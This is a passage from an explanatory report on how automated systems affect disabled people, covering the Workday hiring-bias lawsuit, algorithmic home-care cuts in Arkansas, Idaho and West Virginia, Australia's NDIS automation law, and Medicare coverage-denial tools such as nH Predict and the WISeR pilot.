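His second attempt succeeded in part. The ADA and the laws on race and age discrimination all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company becomes an agent when employers hand it a job they have traditionally done themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by birth date is not an agent, because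 the employer chose the rule. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others.

Lin put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyers. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. The employers have not discriminated on purpose, so if the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. She thought Congress had prevented this result by including "agent" in the definition of "employer".

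Some headlines overstated the ruling. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since it does not find candidates for employers, and the claims that it meant to discriminate by race or age. She let Mobley pursue his claims about the tools' effects on Black, older and disabled applicants. For the disability claim, he alleged that people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on personality tests that many of the employers required. Judges have to assume at this stage that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true, so Lin has not found that the tools discriminate.

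### Which rulings cover disability

| Date | What the court decided | Disability claims |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Dismissed the first complaint, with permission to amend | Dismissed for the time being |
| July 2024 | Accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent | Mobley's continues |
| May 2025 | Let applicants aged 40 and over join a preliminary collective action | Not included |
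| March 2026 | Confirmed that job applicants can sue over the effects of age bias | Dismissed for a second plaintiff, Jill Hughes, with permission to amend |
| June 2026 | Refused to dismiss claims under California law | Hughes's restored |

The judge approved a collective action that covers only age, though reports that describe the case as one about race, age and disability can leave the impression that it covers all three. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) admits people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined this to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that the employer received the result or Workday rejected the applicant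 automatically. A disabled applicant under 40 therefore cannot join, and one aged 40 or over can join only on the basis of age.

Mobley's age, disability and race claims arise from the same rejections but move at different speeds because they follow different procedures. The age discrimination law borrows its procedure from wage law. A judge applies a lenient test before notifying workers, who can then opt in to a shared case. Disability and race claims need an ordinary class action, which has a stricter test at the outset.

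Hughes had survived cancer and has asthma. Lin dismissed her disability claim in March 2026 for lack of facts. In the next version of the complaint, Hughes alleged that hiring tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery, and mark applicants down for them. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that Lin thought the new version connected Hughes's rejections to this kind of screening. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a narrower ruling, in which Lin rejected Workday's objection that the new allegations went beyond what the court had allowed Hughes to add. The same order of 22 June 2026 let the California claims proceed, even for people living elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its Californian headquarters. Lin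 dismissed a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a new theory based on Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them.

In July Lin also refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs have since asked her to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday opposed certification and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three features at issue, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective. Lin will hear arguments on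 9 March 2027.

The disability class will probably be the hardest to certify. Mobley blames personality tests and Hughes blames gaps that illness leaves in a work history, so a single ruling on how the software works might not settle both claims. A disparity is also harder to prove. Lin suggested that the parties could estimate applicants' ages from their graduation dates, but nothing comparable on a résumé identifies people with depression. If the class fails, Mobley and Hughes can continue their own claims, but few people could afford to fight a company this size over one rejection.

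### The rules in December 2026

The EEOC published guidance on the ADA and hiring software in May 2022. The agency warned employers that they could be responsible for a vendor's tool, and advised them to tell applicants how a tool worked and how to ask for an accommodation. It removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration. Employers' duties under the ADA did not change, because the guidance had only explained them, but applicants lost a plain official account of their rights.

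New York City's audit law does not require figures for disability, but its notice rules could help disabled applicants. Employers must tell candidates in advance that they will use an automated tool and explain how to request an accommodation or a different assessment, though they need not grant a request for a different assessment. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has rarely enforced the law. State auditors reported in December 2025 that they had found 17 possible violations in a group of 32 companies where the city had found only one.

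Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have required software developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including by disability, and let rejected applicants appeal to a person. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. Neither version was in force when D.K. applied. In Connecticut, Mills reports, employers have been barred since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

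The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Companies that supply it will have to check their data for bias, keep technical records, design for human oversight and meet accessibility standards. Under strict safeguards, they may process sensitive data such as health records to detect bias, which could help auditors who do not know which applicants are disabled. Employers will have to tell candidates that they are using such a system, and a rejected candidate will be able to ask what part it played in the decision. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act's ban on software that infers people's emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, has applied since February 2025. The European Commission interprets the ban to cover recruitment, so a video interview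 that scored candidates' excitement from their faces or voices would probably break it.

An American applicant therefore still depends mainly on the ADA of 1990, and a European one on older discrimination law for another year.

### Lawsuits judged by Mingus's four parts

For Mingus, the first part of accountability is self-reflection, and American legal procedure can work against it. Workday has tested its tools for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the data. Workday's lawyers had curated it, so attorney-client privilege protected it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Without this protection, some companies might not test at all. But the people with the most reason to see the results cannot see them, and a company that wants to keep its testing private now knows to run it through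 its lawyers.

The case has still forced Workday to disclose information that a rejected applicant could not have obtained by asking. Workday had to explain that one feature compares a résumé with the job posting and grades the match from "strong" to "low". Lin also ordered the company to identify the customers that had used its HiredScore AI features.

Nobody has apologised to Mobley or D.K. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its customers control their own hiring, and that its technology evaluates only job qualifications. A company that believes this has no reason to apologise. D.K. told the ACLU of Oklahoma that the advice about active listening was "not only ignorant" but "deeply offensive". Someone at Intuit could have withdrawn the advice without settling any question about the software.

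Remedies under the ADA depend on the kind of violation and leave little room for what the injured person needs. If a test unintentionally screens people out, a court can award back pay, order the employer to hire someone, or forbid the test. Compensation for distress is available only for intentional discrimination or a failure to accommodate, and that compensation and punitive damages together are capped at $300,000 for the largest employers. D.K. could therefore claim for distress over the missing captions but probably not over a biased score, though the score may have hurt her more. Her complaint asks for whatever relief the Colorado agency has the power to grant, while Mingus would have started by asking D.K. what she needed.

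A lawsuit could do the most by changing how companies behave. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, so one injunction could alter more hiring than years of persuading employers one by one. But nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has ordered a change.

Berne complained that rights strategies serve people who can obtain rights through the law, and both cases support this. D.K. knew that HireVue lacked subtitles because she had raised it at work, knew how to request an accommodation because she was already an employee, and had the ACLU to represent her. An outside applicant with the same level of hearing would have had only the invitation with its technical support address. Mobley suspected a machine partly because the rejections came at night. If they had come during business hours, he would have had less reason to suspect one, and the judge less reason to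 let his case continue. Federal law generally gives an applicant 180 days to file a charge, or 300 in states such as Colorado with their own agency for such charges. D.K. filed after about seven months, which would generally have been too late in a state with the 180-day limit.

The age collective shows how many people this leaves out. Workday had warned that notices might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Only about 15,000 joined, though many of the others would not have qualified. A disability class action would avoid part of this problem, because a class action usually includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. People who never learned that software had scored them could then benefit from a ruling, which is a good reason for disability activists to care about the hearing in March.

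Defenders of the rights approach have a strong reply to Berne, which is that accountability in Mingus's sense needs someone willing to be accountable, and Workday has no relationship with Mobley that it wants to keep. It responds to him because a judge can compel it to, and a company that would never apologise may still change a product to avoid losing in court. Leilani Muir also won her compensation from Alberta in court.

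This reply is right about unwilling companies, but it applies only once somebody has sued. That is why the duty to tell applicants about the software matters so much, although it attracts less attention than audits. If the call centre had to tell every rejected applicant that software had scored her, and what part the score played, the blind woman who ran out of time would know she had a claim while she could still bring it.

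## What happened when algorithms set disabled people's hours of care?

Arkansas began setting hours of home care by formula in January 2016. Unlike rejected job applicants, who may never learn that software scored them, people receiving care noticed the change because their attendants started leaving earlier in the day, but they could not find out why. Disabled people in Arkansas, Idaho and West Virginia challenged such formulas in court and mostly won, but the states were still free to ration care by formula.

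### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

Arkansas's Medicaid home care programme, ARChoices, served about 8,000 elderly and disabled people. Until 2016 a nurse visited each of them and used her judgement to set their hours of care, up to eight a day.

Arkansas's Department of Human Services already used a computerised assessment, ArPath, to decide who qualified for care. In 2016 it extended the tool to hours of care, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. An assessor recorded answers to 286 questions. A formula called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, used about 60 of the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. An assessor who thought someone needed more hours could not add any. A different answer to one question could move a person into another group and reduce their help by hours a day, even if their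 condition had not changed.

Van Toorn quotes Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, as saying that someone with cerebral palsy who had received eight hours of care a day would now probably get four or four and a half, perhaps five.

The code also mistakenly left diabetes and cerebral palsy out of the calculation, so hundreds of people got too few hours. An assessor could not have spotted this from the form, because the answers on it were correct. The official in charge of the programme and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the 16-page algorithm, according to a Legal Aid handout, *ARChoices—Fighting the 4,000 Cuts*.

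Ethel Jacobs was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. Aides looked after her while her son was at work. Her care fell from 46 hours a week to 35. She was one of the 47 per cent of participants who lost hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). Seven other people, who had been getting 40 to 56 hours a week, lost 43 per cent on average. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017) describes them sitting in their own waste, going without meals and risking falls. De Liban also knew of people who got bedsores because nobody was there to turn them, and who missed medical appointments.

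The 43 per cent figure covers only the seven plaintiffs. About 100 people came to Legal Aid in a year, and most of them had been getting at least 40 hours a week and had lost between 20 and 60 per cent. People who lose a lot are more likely to go to a lawyer, so the typical cut across the programme was probably smaller. Some participants gained hours, but the department released no figures on who had gained and who had lost, so nobody outside it could check whether the formula was moving care towards those who needed it most. Legal Aid's cases suggested it was moving care away from them.

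### Two lawsuits and a handout

Legal Aid first helped people appeal the cuts to their own hours, but it often lost. Each hearing dealt with one person's hours, which made it a poor way to challenge the formula used for everyone.

In May 2016, Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in federal court for Jacobs and for Bradley Ledgerwood, a 34-year-old man with cerebral palsy. Its *Legal Aid Files Lawsuit Against DHS* (2016) lists three grounds: the constitutional right to due process, the Medicaid Act and the ADA. Judge D.P. Marshall ruled on due process, finding that the state's letters had not properly explained the change in how it set hours, so people could not challenge their cuts effectively. The state had to stop all reductions until it corrected the letters, which protected several thousand people for some months. It then rewrote the letters, judged them adequate and resumed the cuts.

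The second suit challenged how the state had adopted the formula. Legal Aid offered three times in writing to meet officials, who refused. In January 2017 it sued in state court on behalf of the seven people described above. Arkansas law requires agencies to tell the public about a new rule before adopting it. In November 2017 the state supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department had not given adequate notice, and barred it from using the formula until it had properly adopted a rule. A week later he had to repeat the order, and he told the department's lawyers to explain why he should not hold the department in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

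Neither judge decided that four hours a day was too little for someone who cannot turn over in bed. Lawyers understandably chose procedural arguments because they could win with them. A judge can stop thousands of cuts at once by finding a letter inadequate, but deciding how much care is enough requires hearing about each person's body and the state's finances.

Besides suing, Legal Aid tried to help people on the programme argue for themselves. Its twelve-page handout reproduced part of the algorithm, reported what officials had admitted under oath, and explained how a state could cut care overall and still truthfully point to people who had gained. Clients such as Jacobs's family and Ledgerwood also let Legal Aid publicise their cases by name. These clients took much of the risk, though lawyers seem to have set the strategy.

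### The system that came next

In 2019 Arkansas started using a technically simpler replacement algorithm instead of going back to relying on nurses' judgement. A federal Medicaid official had told the state that it could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who had fought the first system, reports that the new one found 30 per cent of people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many of them lost their care immediately, before they could appeal. The advocates say they told the state more than twenty times that this was illegal.

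Legal Aid sued again in 2019 and 2020, this time seeking damages from the department's secretary, Cindy Gillespie, and other officials personally. One plaintiff had stopped leaving her house and developed skin problems because nobody was cleaning her often enough, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*. In 2023 the department paid $460,000 to settle the litigation and agreed to change its procedures to prevent further improper cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

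The simpler system took all care away from people whose hours the complicated one had only reduced. Much criticism of government software focuses on its complexity, and a 16-page formula that its own managers cannot explain deserves that criticism, but a simpler system can do more harm.

### Idaho and West Virginia

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual Medicaid budget. Contractors visited each person and filled in an inventory of needs by hand, then copied the results into a computer form that calculated the budget. When budgets fell in 2011, the state's letters did not explain the reductions. Participants sued, and the federal court held that they could not effectively challenge the reductions without being told the reasons. The state had to restore earlier budgets, get the court's approval for its letters, and let people copy the documents used to calculate their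 budgets.

That injunction let the state keep using the formula, but in 2016 the same court held that it was too unreliable to satisfy due process, partly because the state had built it from poor data. The state then agreed in a settlement to design a new one. Of the three states' cases, this is the only one in which a court examined whether the formula's results were reliable.

In West Virginia the formula belonged to a contractor, which kept it secret. Participants sued in 2015 after the state refused requests for services above their calculated budgets. In 2016 the judge found their due process claim strong enough to restore their benefits while the case continued. In 2018 he dismissed most of the case because the state had changed its system, so the court never made a final ruling on the old one.

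| State | What the courts required | What they left to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Letters that explain each cut, and public notice before the state adopts a formula | Whether to use a formula, and how many hours to attach to each group |
| Idaho | Restored budgets, approved letters, access to the calculation and a reliable method | Whether to set budgets by formula, and how much to spend overall |
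| West Virginia | Restored benefits during the case | Nearly everything, because the state changed the system before a final ruling |

Due process requires a state to explain its decisions and not make them arbitrarily, but it doesn't require the state to be generous. A state could give everyone in a group three hours of care a day, publish the rule, explain it in a clear letter and apply it accurately. A better letter would have answered most of these judges' objections, though such a state might still face a challenge under the ADA if people had to move into institutions to get enough care.

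### The campaign against "RoboNDIS"

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) had 774,456 participants in March 2026 and pays out more than A$50 billion a year. Each participant gets a budget, and the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, has long used software to help set it.

In 2021 the Australian government proposed a new assessment method. Bill Shorten, then in opposition, called it "RoboPlanning" and objected to its "flawed mathematical formulas", and disability activists adopted the name. The name referred to Robodebt, which had led Australians to distrust welfare software, so campaigners could make people worry about a statistical model without explaining it. The government dropped the proposal that July.

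Shorten became minister for the scheme the next year. In 2023 a coalition of disabled people, families and allies began a campaign against "RoboNDIS", their name for the software already in use. They wanted a royal commission into the agency and tried to organise a class action. The government replied that there was "no massive algorithm program" behind the scheme.

The denial depends on the word "massive". If staff usually adjusted the software's first budget, the government could fairly regard the software as an aid. Van Toorn found signs that they usually did not, but the agency published too little for outsiders to be sure. At a workshop in 2023, Marie Johnson, who co-founded the campaign, raised the further problem that several agencies run systems on the same disabled people and nobody knows their combined effect. If one department flags someone as needing more help, another may treat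 the flag as a reason for suspicion.

### A plan that staff cannot change

In September 2025 the government announced that trained assessors would interview participants using a questionnaire called I-CAN, and that the results would determine their budgets. That December, Guardian Australia reported that managers had told staff at an internal briefing that a computer program would generate the plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. Managers also said that staff would not have to consider independent medical evidence, and that the tribunal hearing appeals could only send a plan back for another assessment.

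Van Toorn told Medianet (2025) that this was "even worse than I anticipated", because the agency had always insisted that humans made the final decision. Disability organisations objected jointly in People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’*, saying the risks were greatest for people with the highest support needs. Thousands signed the petition *Stop Computer-Generated NDIS Plans*, which demanded that staff be able to overturn automated decisions and that appeals not be "a closed loop using the same computer tool".

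The agency answered that I-CAN was "not an automated system" because accredited assessors would conduct the interviews. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) replied that human involvement reduces automation only if the human "has real power over the outcome". Their definition is more useful, because the assessors in Arkansas were also human and could see that the hours were wrong, but could not change them.

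### The law in December 2026

The law on automation is separate from the rules on planning, though press reports have sometimes confused the two. Parliament passed the automation law on 19 August 2026, and it took effect later that month. It lets the agency's chief executive arrange for software to make decisions under listed sections of the scheme's legislation, which mostly concern claims and payments. The agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day, too many to process by hand.

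For those decisions that require judgement, the chief executive must publish a rulebook at least seven days before adopting it. The rulebook must specify circumstances in which the answer is always yes or always no. Software may decide only the cases that fit those circumstances, and a person must decide the rest. The Australian Parliament's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) gives the example of approving a cheap piece of equipment that is on an agreed list and fits the person's plan. If a computer made the decision, any notice of it must include that fact. The chief executive can replace a wrong decision, and people keep any right of appeal they would have had against a human decision.

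Brennan, Sacher and Santow, of the University of Technology Sydney, knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly let software make discretionary decisions. They objected that only the chief executive could replace a wrong decision, which would create a bottleneck, and that nobody could compel the chief executive to consider a request. They also objected that the minister could add to the list of sections that can be automated without a new Act. Parliament can veto an addition, but in principle the whole scheme could be automated this way.

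The list does not yet include the sections that govern the new way of making plans, because the government had not finished designing the process. It has postponed the new planning from mid-2026 to 1 April 2027. Leaving these sections out protects participants less than it seems to, because the law does not require special authority for software that only helps an official decide, for example by calculating a figure or recommending a result. If a program calculates a budget and an official approves it without being able to change it, the government could treat the program as mere assistance. The participant might then get neither the published rulebook nor a notice that a computer had decided.

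Appeals will also be narrower, although the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026) assures participants that their review rights stay the same. A reviewer or the tribunal will be able to ask whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the official applied the budget method correctly. They can order a new assessment, which may lower or raise the budget. But they will no longer review each support in the plan, and they must apply the same budget method as the official.

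Suppose a woman needs help to eat and to use the toilet. The assessor records this accurately and the official applies the method correctly, but the budget pays for two hours of help when she needs four. She objects to the method, but the tribunal has to follow it. She would be much like the people in Arkansas who appealed one by one. Her best hope would be to persuade the government or Parliament to change the rules, or to convince a court that they were unlawful.

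### Do formulas make care fairer or cheaper?

Officials give two main reasons for using formulas, the first of which is consistency. The Australian department blames inconsistent decisions and a growing number of disputes on the lack of a standard way to record what people need. Someone with a sympathetic planner, or with money for a specialist's report, may get more than a neighbour with the same needs. Disabled people have good reason to dislike depending on an official's goodwill, and a standard assessment could help people who struggle to argue for themselves.

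The Arkansas formula gives the same hours for the same answers, but it does not ensure that two assessors record the same answers or that the hours are enough. When the code ignored cerebral palsy, it did so consistently for everyone who had it. A careless nurse harms her own clients, and the next nurse may correct the mistake, but a coding error harms everyone it applies to until somebody examines the code. The Australian government accepts that producing wrong results "at scale" is a central risk of automation.

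Agencies can also keep decisions consistent while allowing human judgement. Officials could start from the formula's figure and depart from it for stated reasons, and the agency could publish how often they did so and for whom. If one office raised budgets far more than another, managers could then investigate. Australia has taken a stricter approach in aged care, where assessors have had to accept the software's result since 2024. Brennan and colleagues report that by March 2026 there had been 834 requests for review and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating the tool. The number of requests does not show how many results were wrong, but the dispute clearly continues.

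The second reason is cost. De Liban told KHOZ, in *Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*, that Arkansas had turned to algorithms to save money. Any savings from a formula depend on how many hours somebody decides to give each group. Legal Aid's handout used invented numbers to show how a programme can cut total hours even when more people gain than lose. If 47 people in every 100 lose six hours a week and the other 53 all gain two, the programme provides 176 fewer hours a week. Without the department's data, nobody could tell how close these numbers were to the real ones.

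Australia has made its main cuts without needing an algorithm. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026) reports that the government expects its changes to keep spending over four years A$37.8 billion below what it would otherwise have been. From 2028 a stricter test of what people can do for themselves will decide who qualifies, and the minister expects about 600,000 participants by the end of the decade, some 174,000 fewer than now. The minister can also reduce whole categories of support. The agency has been cutting some budgets this way since 1 October 2026, and the average for social and community activities is due to fall from about A$31,000 a year to A$26,000. People with psychosocial disabilities, which arise from mental illness, will lose most.

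The law exempts help with eating, washing and toileting from these category cuts, and lets people who need round-the-clock care apply for more money if a cut threatens it, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). The minister has to make the cuts in a public document that Parliament examines, so someone who can no longer afford a support worker at choir practice knows who is responsible. Ethel Jacobs's son, by contrast, had to wait for a federal lawsuit just to learn how the state had arrived at 35 hours.

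### Which changes were structural?

Structural change means changing the budgets, rules and power behind a system as well as its software. By that standard, replacing one formula with another in Arkansas was not structural, as the results show. The Australian government's retreat in 2021 was not structural either, since a later government came back with a different questionnaire and the same aim of standardising budgets.

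Idaho's participants gained access to the documents behind their budgets, so they could question a calculation instead of pleading with an official. A court ruled that Arkansas cannot introduce a care formula without telling the public. The 2023 settlement may matter most in daily life if it keeps care in place during appeals, because people who still have an attendant are much better able to fight. These procedural victories give disabled people more warning and better arguments against cuts, but the same officials still decide how much care they receive.

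The largest structural changes have come from the Australian government, and they mostly reduce what disabled people can claim. The new law gives the minister power over prices and whole categories of support, and it tightens the conditions for entering the scheme and for having a plan reassessed. The government consulted on the bill and amended it after disabled people and their organisations objected. One of those amendments added the seven days' notice of automated rulebooks, which gives people enough time to read a rulebook but hardly enough to get it changed.

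The government has yet to settle the planning rules or how much ability a person must have lost to qualify. It has promised further consultation on the rules, which will contain the budget method that the tribunal has to follow, and will appoint a technical advisory group on the threshold for qualifying. Sins Invalid's principle of leadership by those most affected would give disabled people, including those who need the most care, a deciding share in both decisions, but so far the government has promised only to consult them.

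## How do automated systems affect which treatment disabled people receive?

Arkansas's formula directly set people's hours of care. In medicine, software more often affects treatment through decisions about payment. A doctor and patient may agree on a treatment, but the insurer's software may recommend against paying for it, or a health system may calculate that it costs too much for its benefit. Disabled people are especially likely to be affected by both decisions, because many need a lot of treatment and some calculations give less value to added years of their lives.

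### From a predicted stay to a denial of care

Medicare is the US federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for many younger disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a set amount for each member, so an insurer that spends less on care generally keeps more of the money.

Many Medicare Advantage members go from hospital to a nursing home for rehabilitation. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, owns naviHealth, whose tool nH Predict estimates how long these patients will need to stay. It does this by comparing each patient with about six million others in a database, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* by Wendell Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry.

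Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis breaks her hip, and the tool projects that she will need 17 days in a nursing home. On day 15 the insurer notifies her that it will stop paying in two days. She, or someone acting for her, has until noon the next day to ask an independent reviewer to overturn the decision. If she misses the deadline or loses, she can try slower appeals, but meanwhile she has to pay for the nursing home herself or go home, perhaps before she can get out of bed safely.

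Seventeen days may be an accurate average stay for people who break a hip but too short for someone who could barely walk before she fell. If the figure is a median, about half of patients will stay longer. The recorded stays may also be shorter than earlier patients needed if an insurer ended them early.

The effect of a projected length of stay depends on how strictly the insurer follows it. Potter cites naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. For a 17-day projection, 1 per cent is about four hours. Even if the target applied to the average of a worker's cases, other patients would have to leave earlier than projected to offset each one who stayed an extra week.

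In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they could not end a patient's care after a hospital stay based on a predicted length of stay alone, and that they had to consider the patient's own condition. Insurers can still use a prediction as one factor, and a patient given two days' notice that care will end has little chance of finding out how much it counted.

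### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company had let the nH Predict algorithm override doctors.

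The plaintiffs also allege that the company knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate. They infer this figure from appeals. According to the complaint, about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be well below 90 per cent. But if one in five of the unchallenged denials was wrong, nearly 20,000 people would have wrongly lost care, while only 180 would have got it back.

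Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers across the industry denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients or doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these denials, and that more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. Some succeeded because a doctor sent in a missing document, so not every reversal means that the insurer misjudged the information it originally had.

UnitedHealthcare says the allegations are unfounded and that medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In a statement quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), it described nH Predict as a guide that helps staff tell families what care a patient may need.

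In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides state law on the same matters. He let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty to deal in good faith. He also excused them from first completing Medicare's own appeals, as DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025) explains. The surviving claims depend on a promise in UnitedHealthcare's plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide on coverage, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* in the trade publication Becker's.

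The families' best remaining argument is therefore that the software made the decisions. If they prove this, they could win even for a patient whom a careful doctor would also have discharged. A patient whose doctor reviewed the file and got it wrong would have a much weaker claim. The case may establish that insurers must have people make decisions where they have promised to, but it probably won't settle how much rehabilitation a disabled person should get.

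In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, wholly or partly, the families' requests for UnitedHealth's documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the families' deadline for expert evidence supporting a class action to September. The families want to recover part of their premiums, arguing that members paid for a better plan than they got. By August UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence about premiums, which the families called too late in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Three years after the families sued, no court has decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement or how often it was wrong. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar class action.

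### Asking permission in traditional Medicare

Under prior authorisation, a doctor asks an insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million such requests in 2023, while traditional Medicare decided fewer than 400,000. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which extends traditional Medicare's use of prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

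The pilot began with 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and kyphoplasty (an operation on fractured vertebrae). Officials had reason to review such services, because Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, had risen nearly 700 per cent in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). Unnecessary operations also injure people, so a good review would protect some patients.

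A doctor sends the patient's records to the company, which is supposed to answer within three days, or two if delay could seriously endanger the patient. The software can approve a request without human review, but a clinician has to review every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

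A formal appeal is harder to reach. Refusing a request in advance does not count as denying a claim, so the patient cannot appeal the refusal. Katten's *CMS Releases FAQ Discussing New WISeR Model* explains that the doctor has to warn the patient that Medicare may not pay, give the treatment anyway, and submit the bill. If Medicare's contractor rejects the bill, the doctor or patient can appeal. This route is closed to patients if they can't risk the cost or their doctor won't. Disabled people under 65 on Medicare are often poor, since most of them qualify by being unable to work.

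The companies also have a financial interest in refusing requests. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns a share of the money Medicare saves when it refuses a request that does not meet Medicare's criteria. It earns nothing if the doctor resubmits successfully or wins an appeal. If a company wrongly refuses 100 requests and doctors get 30 of those refusals reversed, it can still be paid for the 70 patients who gave up, unless an auditor catches the mistakes.

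CMS replies that the company bears the cost of every resubmission, gets paid only once per patient for each service, and can lose its contract for inaccurate decisions. These are real deterrents, but the routine penalty is small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that obtained the programme's records through a lawsuit, reports that a low quality score cuts a company's payments by 5 to 10 per cent.

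### What WISeR has done so far

Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University published the first study of WISeR's effects in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country, before the programme and during its first six months. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell 15 per cent relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell about 20 per cent. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which is good evidence that WISeR caused the drop.

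The effect on injections fell from about 21 per cent in the first quarter to 9 per cent in the second, but for the other services it fell only slightly, from 21 to 18 per cent. Doctors may have learned to write successful requests, or the companies may have fixed their early problems. Michael Barnett, a co-author and physician, told the Brown University School of Public Health that researchers need to watch whether the extra work is worthwhile if few decisions about care change.

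The study could not determine whether the missing injections were wasteful or necessary, so the 15 per cent fall may have spared patients useless treatment or seriously harmed them by denying them pain relief. The published results also do not separate disabled people under 65 from older patients, so they cannot show whether the programme affects disabled people more.

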